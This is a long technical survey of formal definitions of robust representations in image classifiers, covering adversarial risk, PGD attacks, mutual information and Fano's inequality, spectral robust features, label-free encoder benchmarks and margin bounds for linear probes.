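# Formal definitions of robust representations and what they imply for the adversarial vulnerability of downstream models

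## Representations, downstream classifiers and adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known case, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the pictures. A human viewer sees no difference between them.

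Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by the large number of pixels in an image. A linear unit multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n coordinates by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with n even though ε stays fixed, and n is many thousands for a photograph. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under this attack with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

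Many classifiers consist of two parts. An encoder g, also called a representation, maps an input x to a vector of numbers z = g(x), the features of x. A downstream classifier h maps the features to a label, so the full model is h(g(x)). Developers often train the encoder once on a large collection of unlabelled data, then freeze it and fit a small h for each new task. A linear h is called a linear probe. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) trained an encoder that reduces an image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, to 64 numbers, and put either a linear probe or a two-layer network on top. Researchers can choose where to split a network into g and h. In other experiments, Zhu, Zhang and Evans used the logits, the ten class scores just before the decision, as the representation,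 which leaves h little to do except pick the largest.

The split between the encoder g and the downstream classifier h matters in practice because large encoders are expensive to train and many applications share one. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, point out that a weakness in a public encoder can carry over to the applications built on it, and that an attacker with access only to the encoder can fool a classifier even if h is private. It also makes sense to study g separately because h receives only the feature vector z. If an attacker can alter images of a cat and a dog so that g maps both to the same z, no h can label both correctly. The encoder therefore limits how robust any classifier built on it can be, though a poorly designed h can be much less robust than that limit allows. Formal definitions of robust representations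 are attempts to determine this limit from g and the data, before anyone has chosen h.

### Adversarial risk and its measurement

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance, in a chosen metric, that an attacker may move an input. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. For images the usual metric is the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Zhu and colleagues used ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST budget is much larger, but nearly all of those pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

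The adversarial risk of a classifier f is the probability that a random example has a misclassified point within its budget:

AdvRisk_ε(f) = Pr[ some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y ],

where (x, y) is a random input with its true label. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate, Risk(f). The adversarial gap is the difference, AdvRisk_ε(f) − Risk(f). A conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues had 86.33% accuracy on clean images and 0.07% under attack, a gap of about 86 percentage points. With adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked images, the figures were 70.71% and 40.50%, and the gap shrank to about 30 points. The gap is a poor guide by itself. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image has a gap of zero and is wrong nine times in ten.

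Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compared definitions of adversarial risk and found that they differ in what the attacker may do and that some are not well defined for every classifier. The definition above keeps the original label y as the right answer after the perturbation, so even the best possible classifier can have positive adversarial risk. The risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart, since otherwise the attacker can move examples of two classes to a common point.

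Nobody can check every point of a ball in thousands of dimensions, so researchers search it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. The search starts at x or at a random point near it. Each step moves the current point a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss L, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the true label, and then projects the result back into the allowed ball:

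x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇ₓL(x_t, y) ).

The attacker repeats this for a number of steps, often from several random starts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

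A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better attack may succeed. PGD therefore gives a lower estimate of adversarial risk, and robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is an upper estimate of 1 − AdvRisk. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked more than 50 published models with a combination of four methods and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. One cause was rounding. When a network's logits are very large, its confidence rounds to 100%, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the logits of one CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which changes none of the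 model's decisions, the measured robust accuracy fell sharply.

### Entropy, mutual information and Fano's inequality

Some definitions of robust features rest on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a discrete random variable X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates entropy with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the four outsiders, 1/64. Someone who reports many results by telegraph saves effort by using short codes for likely winners, such as one binary digit for the favourite, two for the next horse and six for an outsider. This code averages 2 digits per race, which is the entropy, and no unambiguous code has a lower average. If all eight horses were equally likely to win, the lowest possible average would be 3 digits.

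Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the average entropy of X that remains once Z is known. Suppose Z records only whether the favourite won. Half the time it did, and no uncertainty is left. In the other half, seven horses remain, with an entropy that again works out at 2 bits. The average remainder is 1 bit, so I(X;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Z is here a crude encoder of X, and it keeps half of the information. The quantity is symmetric, I(X;Z) = I(Z;X), and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Authors who use natural logarithms count in nats, of which one is about 1.44 bits. For continuous variables an integral over probability densities replaces the sum, and that version needs care when Z is an exact function of X, as it is in most networks.

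Processing cannot add information. If W depends on X only through Z, as the output W = h(Z) of a downstream classifier does, then

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z).

This is the data-processing inequality. The proof in Bédard takes the information that Z and W jointly give about X and splits it in two ways:

I(X;W) + I(X;Z|W) = I(X;Z) + I(X;W|Z).

The last term is zero because W adds no information about X once Z is known. Since I(X;Z|W) cannot be negative, the inequality follows. The same argument applies to the true label Y. The features depend on the label only through the input, so a prediction can carry no more information about the label than the features carry about the input: I(Y;h(Z)) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

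Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Let V be the unknown quantity with |V| possible values, V̂ any guess at it, and P the probability that the guess is wrong. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the general form as

H(V|V̂) ≤ H₂(P) + P log(|V| − 1),

where H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability P. Their explanation goes by two questions. To remove the uncertainty left after the guess, first ask whether the guess was right, which is worth H₂(P). If it was wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time, there remain |V| − 1 candidates, worth at most log(|V| − 1). When all values of V are equally likely, a simpler and slightly weaker form follows:

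P ≥ 1 − ( I(V;V̂) + log 2 ) / log |V|.

Ten equally common classes have an entropy of log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a prediction that carries 1 bit of information about the label must be wrong at least 1 − 2/3.32, or about 40%, of the time. If the prediction carries no information, the simple form gives a minimum error of only 70%, while the general form gives the true value, 90%. For two classes, the simple form is uninformative because its lower bound is never above zero, and Scarlett and Cevher recommend I(V;V̂) ≥ log 2 − H₂(P) instead. By this bound, a prediction that carries half a bit about a balanced two-way label has an error of at least 11%.

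Fano's inequality implies that a classifier must make errors when the representation carries too little information, but it doesn't imply that a representation with plenty of information about the input is enough to predict the label. For example, an encoder could preserve the background of every photograph in detail and lose the animal the classifier has to identify.

### Shifting a whole distribution by at most ε

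Mutual information is a property of a distribution of inputs, not of a single image, so measuring how much of it survives an attack requires describing the attack as a change to the whole distribution. The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures the size of such a change. A coupling of two distributions μ and μ′ pairs starting points x, distributed as μ, with end points x′, distributed as μ′. The distance W∞(μ, μ′) is the largest displacement between paired points, ignoring events of probability zero, under the coupling that makes this displacement as small as possible. As Pydi and Jog explain, the distance is at most ε exactly when all the probability can be carried from μ to μ′ without moving any of it further than ε. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around μ is the set of all distributions that can be reached from μ in this way.

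The more familiar Wasserstein distances W₁ and W₂ average over displacements, so they would allow very different attacks than W∞ does. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which all the probability starts at 0 and a fraction t of it moves to 1. The distance W_p between the two distributions is t^{1/p}, so t = 0.01 gives W₁ = 0.01 and W₂ = 0.1, but W∞ = 1. A small W₁ budget would therefore let an attacker replace one image in a hundred with something unrecognisable if the rest were left unchanged.

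For average losses, maximizing over the ball is equivalent to the pointwise attack. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* proves that, for a finite sample and a suitably regular loss, the largest average loss over the ball equals the average of the largest losses within each sample's radius. Each sample's probability must stay within its radius, so its average loss cannot exceed the largest loss there, and the attacker reaches this bound by moving every sample to its worst point. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the same equality for a general starting distribution. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the attacker may shift each class separately, the largest average loss over the ball is the adversarial risk.

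Mutual information does not decompose in this way. Whether perturbing one image destroys information depends on how the other images are perturbed. Information is lost if the image's features come to overlap with those of another image, but perhaps not if that other image's features have shifted at the same time. The attacker therefore has to choose all the perturbations together, which makes the worst case much harder to find than in ordinary PGD.

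### Five tests for a definition

A definition of robust representations should first exclude constant features. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector is perfectly stable, and every classifier built on it has an adversarial gap of zero, but the encoder is useless. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that, in practice, some methods of training encoders without labels, which reward the encoder for giving similar inputs similar features, can collapse to a constant representation.

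A definition of robustness should also give the same result when someone rescales the features. If every feature is divided by 1,000, each perturbation moves the features a thousandth as far, yet a linear probe with weights 1,000 times larger makes exactly the same decisions as before. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to definitions that measure raw movement, since a developer could improve the score just by shrinking the features.

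A definition of robust representations is useful if it supports a theorem about downstream classifiers. Two kinds of theorem are worth having: a guarantee that some classifier h on top of the representation g will be robust, or a proof that no h can be. They need different evidence, and a definition may support one without the other. A correlation between a score and robust accuracy across a few networks is weaker support, particularly because robust accuracy is measured with an attack that may have missed the worst case.

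The quantity has to be computable, at least approximately, from a finite sample and a real network. Most candidates contain a worst case over the ε-ball. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call this intractable for a general encoder and use gradient attacks instead. An approximation can support a bound only if we know whether it overestimates or underestimates the true value.

Finally, a definition should use labels only when necessary. A public encoder serves tasks its makers have not thought of, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska add that labels can be incomplete, misleading or stereotyping. *Adversarially Robust Representations*, Zhu's summary of the 2020 work, also lists independence from labels as a desirable property, along with invariance under rescaling. This test is a preference more than a requirement, because it conflicts with the demand for theorems. An encoder that loses colour information under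 attack may still be adequate for reading digits but useless for sorting ripe fruit from unripe, and no definition can distinguish these cases without labels.

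## Definitions based on how far the features move

The most direct way to define a robust feature is to limit how far an attacker can move its value. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, took this route because robust classifiers had proved so hard to train. They set the labels aside and looked for functions that a small perturbation cannot change much, hoping that a reasonably smooth classifier on top would inherit the stability. For a single feature g, a function from inputs to real numbers, the definition has three parameters. The feature is (ε, δ, γ)-robust if

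Pr[ some x′ within ε of x has |g(x) − g(x′)| ≥ δ ] ≤ γ,

where x is a random input. With ε = 8/255, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, for instance, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the feature by 0.5 or more on at most 5% of inputs. If g is itself a binary classifier with outputs 0 and 1, a shift of 1 is a changed decision, so an (ε, 1, γ)-robust classifier has an adversarial gap of at most γ.

A constant function passes this test for every positive δ. Garg and colleagues exclude constants in a second version of the definition, which covers a whole dataset at once. A function F takes n points X = (x₁, …, xₙ) and assigns a number to each of them. It is (ε, δ)-robust for X if

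‖F(X) − F(X′)‖ ≤ δ

for every dataset X′ that an attacker can produce by moving each point at most ε. The bars stand for Euclidean length, so δ² limits the sum of the n squared changes. F must also meet two conditions. The squared deviations of its values from their mean must add up to 1, which forces the values to vary. And if someone lists the points in a different order, F must return the same values in that new order.

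The variance condition sets the scale for judging δ. If n squared deviations sum to 1, a typical value lies about 1/√n from the mean. Garg and colleagues note that 99% of the points move by no more than 10δ/√n, so with δ = 0.1 nearly all points move by no more than the typical spread. With δ near 1, the bound is about ten times that spread, so the guarantee is weak.

### A feature from the second eigenvector

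Garg and colleagues construct such a feature from the distances between the data points. Choose a threshold T and draw a graph in which two points share an edge if they lie within T of each other. The Laplacian L of the graph is a matrix with each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every pair that shares an edge, and 0 elsewhere. For any list v of n numbers, one per point,

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all edges.

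This sum is small when neighbours have similar values. It is zero for a constant list, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is 0, with a constant eigenvector. Among lists with mean 0 and squared length 1, the second eigenvector v₂ minimises the sum, and the minimum is the second eigenvalue λ₂. F assigns to each point its entry in v₂. The variance condition then holds automatically, and close points get similar values where the graph's structure allows.

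An attack that moves each point by at most ε changes each distance by at most 2ε. The graph of the perturbed data therefore contains every edge of the graph with threshold T − 2ε and no edge that is missing from the graph with threshold T + 2ε. With λ⁻ and λ⁺ for the eigenvalues of these two graphs, the theorem is

‖F(X) − F(X′)‖ ≤ 2√2 · √[ (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) ],

up to a reversal of all signs, which a linear classifier can absorb.

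To prove the bound, let v′ be the second eigenvector after the attack. Adding edges can only increase the sum of squares, so the sum for v′ on the sparser graph is at most λ₂⁺. We can split v′ into a part along the sparser graph's second eigenvector, with weight α, and a perpendicular part, with weight β, where α² + β² = 1. The perpendicular part contributes at least β²λ₃⁻ to the sum, so α²λ₂⁻ + β²λ₃⁻ ≤ λ₂⁺, which rearranges to β² ≤ (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻). When β is small, v′ is close to the sparser graph's eigenvector. The same argument applies to the eigenvector before the attack, so the triangle inequality bounds the distance between the eigenvectors before and after the attack. Two unit vectors are at most √2 apart if we can flip the sign of one, so the bound is informative only when the ratio of eigenvalue gaps is below 1/4.

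The ratio is zero when the data form two well-separated clusters. Suppose points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T = 6ε. After any attack, distances within a cluster are at most 6ε and distances between clusters are at least 8ε, so the graph still consists of the same two pieces. If the clusters are equally large, F assigns 1/√n to every point in one and −1/√n to every point in the other, both before and after the attack.

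Garg and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction, which limits how robust any function on a dataset can be. Draw the graph with threshold ε, and let d be the largest number of neighbours that any point has in it. Every F that meets the two conditions and is (ε, δ)-robust satisfies

δ² ≥ λ₂ / (d + 1).

An attacker can swap two points that lie within ε of each other. If the attacker swaps many disjoint pairs at once, the condition on order forces F to swap their values too, so the squared differences across these pairs sum to at most δ². A theorem of graph theory lets us divide all the edges into at most d + 1 groups of disjoint pairs. The sum over all edges is therefore at most (d + 1)δ², and so is λ₂, the smallest value this sum can take. Garg and colleagues derive from this that if any robust function exists for budget ε, the spectral feature with threshold 2ε/3 is robust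 for budget ε/6, with a δ that grows by a factor depending on d and on the gap between the second and third eigenvalues. The result requires dense data, because if the graph falls into separate pieces, λ₂ is zero and the inequality holds trivially. Garg and colleagues expect that real datasets would often have to be extremely large to avoid this, and call the bound mainly of theoretical interest.

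The experiments are suggestive at best. Garg and colleagues computed 20 spectral features for 11,000 MNIST digits and fitted a linear classifier to them. With weighted edges between all pairs of images, the classifier beat a small adversarially trained network at large perturbations. However, both models were tested on images made to attack the network (a transfer attack), because gradients through an eigenvector computation take an enormous amount of computation. Only the network therefore faced an attack designed for it, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the result. In a second experiment, they formed a dataset from each of the 45 pairs of digits, computed the eigenvalue bound for each, and trained a robust network on each. After they removed one outlier, the correlation between the bound and the networks' error under attack was 0.52.

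The construction is also hard to use in practice as an encoder. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* that computing the feature of a new image requires adding the image to the graph and finding the eigenvector again.

### Dividing the features by 100

If a feature is (ε, 0.5, 0.05)-robust, dividing it by 100 makes it (ε, 0.005, 0.05)-robust. A linear probe can offset the division with larger weights, so the adversarial risk stays the same even though δ is 100 times smaller, and the definition fails the rescaling test. A value of δ is therefore meaningful only when the scale of the features is fixed. The adversarial sensitivity score, which averages the largest movement over inputs, has the same weakness.

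Zhu and colleagues raise this objection against Garg and colleagues without distinguishing the two versions of the definition. It applies only to the version for single inputs. The variance condition in the dataset version rules out this rescaling, because dividing the features by 100 makes the squared deviations sum to 1/10,000 instead of 1.

The variance condition doesn't exclude every useless feature. If a dataset has one outlier, further than T + 2ε from every other point, and the other points form a connected graph that stays connected under attack, the second eigenvector gives the outlier a value near 1 and the other points almost the same value near 0. This feature has the required variance and is perfectly robust, but it only separates one image from the rest. For the digit pairs, Garg and colleagues used the smallest threshold at which every image had at least one neighbour, which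 rules out single outliers but not small isolated groups.

Awasthi and colleagues fix the scale by restricting the encoder instead. They allow only orthogonal projections, which map each input to the nearest point of a lower-dimensional subspace and so cannot shrink all features arbitrarily. The largest movement is exactly ε times a number that depends on the subspace. For an ℓ∞ budget and n pixels, this number lies between 1 and √n. After a standard change of coordinates in one colour channel of CIFAR-10, where √n = 32, it was between 19 and 21 for 200-dimensional subspaces that kept more than 99% of the signal. Because projections are linear, this approach excludes the nonlinear encoders used in practice.

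A third option is to use only relative distances. *SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) links each data point to its nearest neighbours in two graphs, one based on inputs and one on outputs, and bounds how much further apart two points can be in the output graph than in the input graph. Dividing the outputs by 100 doesn't change the score, because each point keeps the same nearest neighbours.

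### Movement relative to other images

Petrov and Kwiatkowska developed the relative approach furthest for pretrained encoders. They search for perturbations with PGD, but replace the classification loss with a distance between feature vectors. An untargeted attack pushes the features of an image as far as possible from where they started. A targeted attack pulls them towards the features of another image. Neither needs a label or a downstream classifier. Write x̂ for the result of an untargeted attack on x. The main measures are:

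- The universal quantile is the share of pairs of clean images whose features lie no further apart than g(x̂) lies from g(x). A value of 99% means that the attack moved the features further than the distance between almost any two images.
- The breakaway risk is the probability that g(x̂) lies closer to the features of another random image than to g(x).
- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images for which no other image in the dataset lies closer to g(x̂) than the original does.
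- The overlap risk concerns pairs of images, x and x′, each of which the attacker perturbs towards the other. It is the probability that the perturbed x′ ends up closer to g(x) than the perturbed x does.
- The adversarial margin is the difference between those last two distances, divided by the distance between g(x) and g(x′). A negative margin means overlap.

Overlap in this sense is weaker evidence than a feature collision, in which the two feature vectors coincide. On a line, the features of the two perturbed images would have to meet as they passed each other, but in many dimensions they can pass without meeting.

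All five measures compare one feature distance with another, so dividing every feature by 100 does not change them, but rescaling features unequally can. Suppose a feature varies between images but hardly moves under attack, and someone multiplies it by 1,000. That feature then dominates every distance between clean images, so movement in the other features looks negligible and the universal quantile drops towards zero. The classifiers that one can build are still as vulnerable as before, because a linear probe can undo the change by dividing one weight by 1,000. Garg and colleagues had similarly noted that a linear classifier can absorb any invertible linear map of the features, and they state their bound for several features only up to such a map.

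### The benchmark

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared six encoders trained without labels and one conventional supervised network, all based on ResNet50, on images from the PASS dataset. With ε = 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and 50 attack steps, the median universal quantile was 99.9% for all seven. The encoders differed under shorter attacks. After five steps, the median was 14% for PixPro and 81% for AMDIM.

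No encoder was best on all measures. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk of the seven but the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times that of SimCLR, which had the lowest. Breakaway risk is the probability that a single random image lies closer to the attacked features than the original does. Even at SimCLR's 0.039%, a collection of 10,000 images would contain about four such images, which is why nearest-neighbour accuracy was close to zero for every encoder. A small breakaway risk together with a universal quantile of 99.9% suggests that the attack moves features a long way in directions in which clean images differ little, without bringing them near the features of other images.

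Petrov and Kwiatkowska then tested whether they could improve an encoder on these measures. They took MOCOv2, which is trained to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images, and continued its training for ten passes through the data with attacked images added. Of the three kinds of attack they tried, the one that directly maximized MOCOv2's training loss gave the best results on the measures. The table shows the encoder fine-tuned with that attack, along with MOCOv3, a related encoder with a transformer architecture, fine-tuned the same way.

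| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Overlap risk | Impersonation, 3 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 0.1% | 34.3% | 23.2% | 91.0% |
| SimCLR | 0.039% | 0.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 88.6% |
| MOCOv2 | 0.254% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 34.2% | 76.4% |
| MOCOv2, fine-tuned | 0.000% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 71.9% |
| MOCOv3 | 0.230% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 90.2% |
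| MOCOv3, fine-tuned | 0.285% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 22.7% | 95.4% |

On the label-free measures for MOCOv2, fine-tuning raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 0% to 64.4%, cut overlap risk from 91.8% to 0%, and raised the median adversarial margin from −16.5% to 76%. The fine-tuned encoders also did better under center smoothing, which gives probabilistic guarantees instead of attack results. However, fine-tuning lowered linear-probe accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 67.4% to 57.2%.

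The last two columns show how often impersonation attacks fooled a downstream classifier. In these attacks, the attacker knows the encoder but not the classifier. Petrov and Kwiatkowska paired pictures of cats and dogs that a linear probe had classified correctly, perturbed each picture until its features resembled those of the other, and counted how often this fooled the probe. With three attack steps, fine-tuning MOCOv2 cut the success rate by more than half. With 50 steps, the rate fell only from 76.4% to 71.9%, even though fine-tuning had reduced the measured overlap risk from above 90% to zero.

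Part of the explanation is that the attacks differ in strength. To estimate the overlap risk, Petrov and Kwiatkowska used ten steps of 0.001, so no pixel could move more than 0.01 from its random starting point, although the budget was 0.05. For the impersonations they display, they used 50 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.10. A stronger search might have found overlap, so the 0% is a lower estimate. The attacks also differ in aim. A perturbed cat image only has to cross the probe's decision boundary, which may lie well short of the dog's features. However, Petrov and Kwiatkowska observe that successful impersonations against the fine-tuned MOCOv2 have visible distortions, some of which resemble parts of the other animal, so a person checking the images could notice them.

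Fine-tuning MOCOv3 reduced its overlap risk from 62.8% to 4.4%, but the impersonation rate after 50 steps rose from 90.2% to 95.4%. Among the seven ResNet50 models, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but the highest impersonation rate after 50 steps, while MOCOv2 had one of the highest overlap risks and the lowest impersonation rate. These results suggest that a low overlap risk at a few steps is weak evidence that a classifier will resist an attacker who takes many more steps.

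These measures treat movement in every direction alike, but a classifier is only sensitive to some directions. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) accounts for this by tracking the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's. Across 42 frozen vision encoders with linear heads, ranking models by how far this margin drifted under a short attack consistently indicated which would collapse under a longer one. The measure needs labels and a trained head, so it cannot assess an encoder in isolation.

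### Displacement and accuracy on 48 small networks

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared feature movement with accuracy under attack in 48 small networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. They trained three of the networks normally and the other 45 adversarially, each with one of three attacks at one of five budgets, using three random seeds for each combination. All three attacks take a single step along the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack from the panda example, moves every pixel by ε. The other two rescale the whole gradient, either to a fixed length (which they label ℓ₂) or to a fixed largest entry (ℓ∞).

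To measure how far the features move, Ismalej and colleagues compressed the 64 values of the last hidden layer to three coordinates, then divided the average movement under attack by the median distance between two clean images. Rescaling the features does not change this normalized displacement.

The ℓ∞ defence lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained against. At the largest budget, its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, compared with 33 for FGSM and 40 for ℓ₂. But its features moved the most when averaged over all three attacks, while those of the FGSM defence moved the least. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and feature stability can rank the same defences in opposite ways. The reversal here was only partial, because the ℓ∞ defence went from first to last but FGSM still ranked above ℓ₂.

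Most of this reversal comes from the unequal strength of the attacks. At the largest budget, FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack have the same nominal ε of 32/255, but FGSM changes every pixel by that amount, while the ℓ∞ attack makes a change that large only to the pixels with the largest gradient. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 2.63 for FGSM and 0.64 for ℓ∞, so the ℓ∞ defence was tested against a much weaker attack. When all the networks faced FGSM at this budget, the two rankings agreed, with FGSM training best, followed by ℓ₂, ℓ∞ and no defence. Single-step attacks are also weak by current standards, and Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that small fully connected networks on MNIST may not represent larger models.

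The measures still differ under the shared attack. Without a defence, accuracy fell by 85.6 points and the normalized displacement was 0.414. Training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced the loss of accuracy by 16% and the displacement by 28%, whereas training on FGSM reduced the loss of accuracy by 62% and the displacement by 50%.

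## What limited feature movement guarantees for a classifier

A classifier can be fragile even when its encoder's features move little under attack, because large classifier weights amplify small movements. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two results for linear probes that account for both the movement and the weights. A linear probe computes a score W_j · g(x) for each class j, where W_j is row j of its weight matrix W, and picks the class with the highest score.

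### A bound on the loss

Nern and colleagues measure movement by the adversarial sensitivity score. For n images it is

AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖,

where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget ε. The score requires no labels. It limits how much the expected loss can rise under attack:

L_adv − L ≤ ‖W‖ · C · AS + B · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n ),

with probability at least 1 − ρ. L is the expected loss on clean inputs, and L_adv is the expected value of the worst loss within the budget. For classification, ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W. C is the loss's Lipschitz constant, which means that if no class score changes by more than t, the loss changes by at most C·t. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and for this loss C = 2. B is the largest value the loss can take. The last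 term allows for sampling error and is usually small: with B = 10, ρ = 0.05 and 10,000 images it comes to 0.14.

The proof first bounds the change in the classifier's scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so a feature movement d changes the score of class j by at most ‖W_j‖·‖d‖. The Lipschitz constant turns this into a bound on the change in loss. The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value. This step assumes that the classifier was chosen independently of the sample, so the n images must not be the ones used to train the probe.

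Shrinking the features lowers the sensitivity score but not its product with ‖W‖, because the equivalent probe's weights grow to compensate. However, the bound limits the rise in loss under attack, not the number of mistakes. Halving all the probe's weights halves the bound without changing any decision. Nern and colleagues conclude that penalizing large weights helps robustness to transfer. In one of their tests, on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced ‖W‖ from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. Some of that improvement may therefore only reflect less confident predictions.

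### The margin condition

The other result concerns decisions directly. Suppose the probe predicts class y for an input x, and let m_j be the margin by which the score of y exceeds that of class j. If an attack moves the features by a vector d, the new margin is

m_j + (W_y − W_j) · d ≥ m_j − ‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖d‖,

again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The margin stays positive as long as ‖d‖ is less than m_j / ‖W_y − W_j‖. The prediction therefore cannot change if the largest movement an attacker can cause is smaller than this ratio for every rival class j.

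If the predicted class outscores a second class by a margin of 3.0, and their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1.5, the features can move by up to 3.0/1.5 = 2.0 before the two scores can be equal. A third class might score 4.0 below the predicted class, with a weight difference of length 2.5. Its ratio is only 4.0/2.5 = 1.6, so it sets the limit even though its score is lower than the second class's.

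The ratio is the distance from g(x) to the boundary between the two classes. A movement of that length straight towards the boundary produces a tie, so no condition based only on length can allow a larger movement. Many robust images still fail the condition, because the attacker may be able to move their features far only in directions roughly parallel to the boundary. The condition guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If the movement is a true maximum, the share of images that meet the condition and are classified correctly is a lower bound on 1 − AdvRisk.

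### Tests with two robust encoders

Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained encoders from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. One was trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. They fitted linear probes for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (landscapes, buildings and streets). They ran two 20-step PGD attacks, one to raise the classifier's loss and one to move the features. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

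| Encoder | Task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0% | 0% |
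| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the margin condition withstood the attack, as the theorem predicts. But the condition misses many robust images, including at least two thirds of those that the probe still classified correctly under attack with the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10. The loss bound is even looser. In the same case, it allows a rise of 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so a bound of 8.6 is almost useless for judging accuracy.

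The sensitivity score does not rank tasks by robust accuracy, even for one encoder at one budget. The CIFAR-100 encoder's features moved twice as far on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the Fashion-MNIST probe kept 67% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the CIFAR-10 probe kept 60%. Wider margins can offset larger feature movements, and the score does not account for margins.

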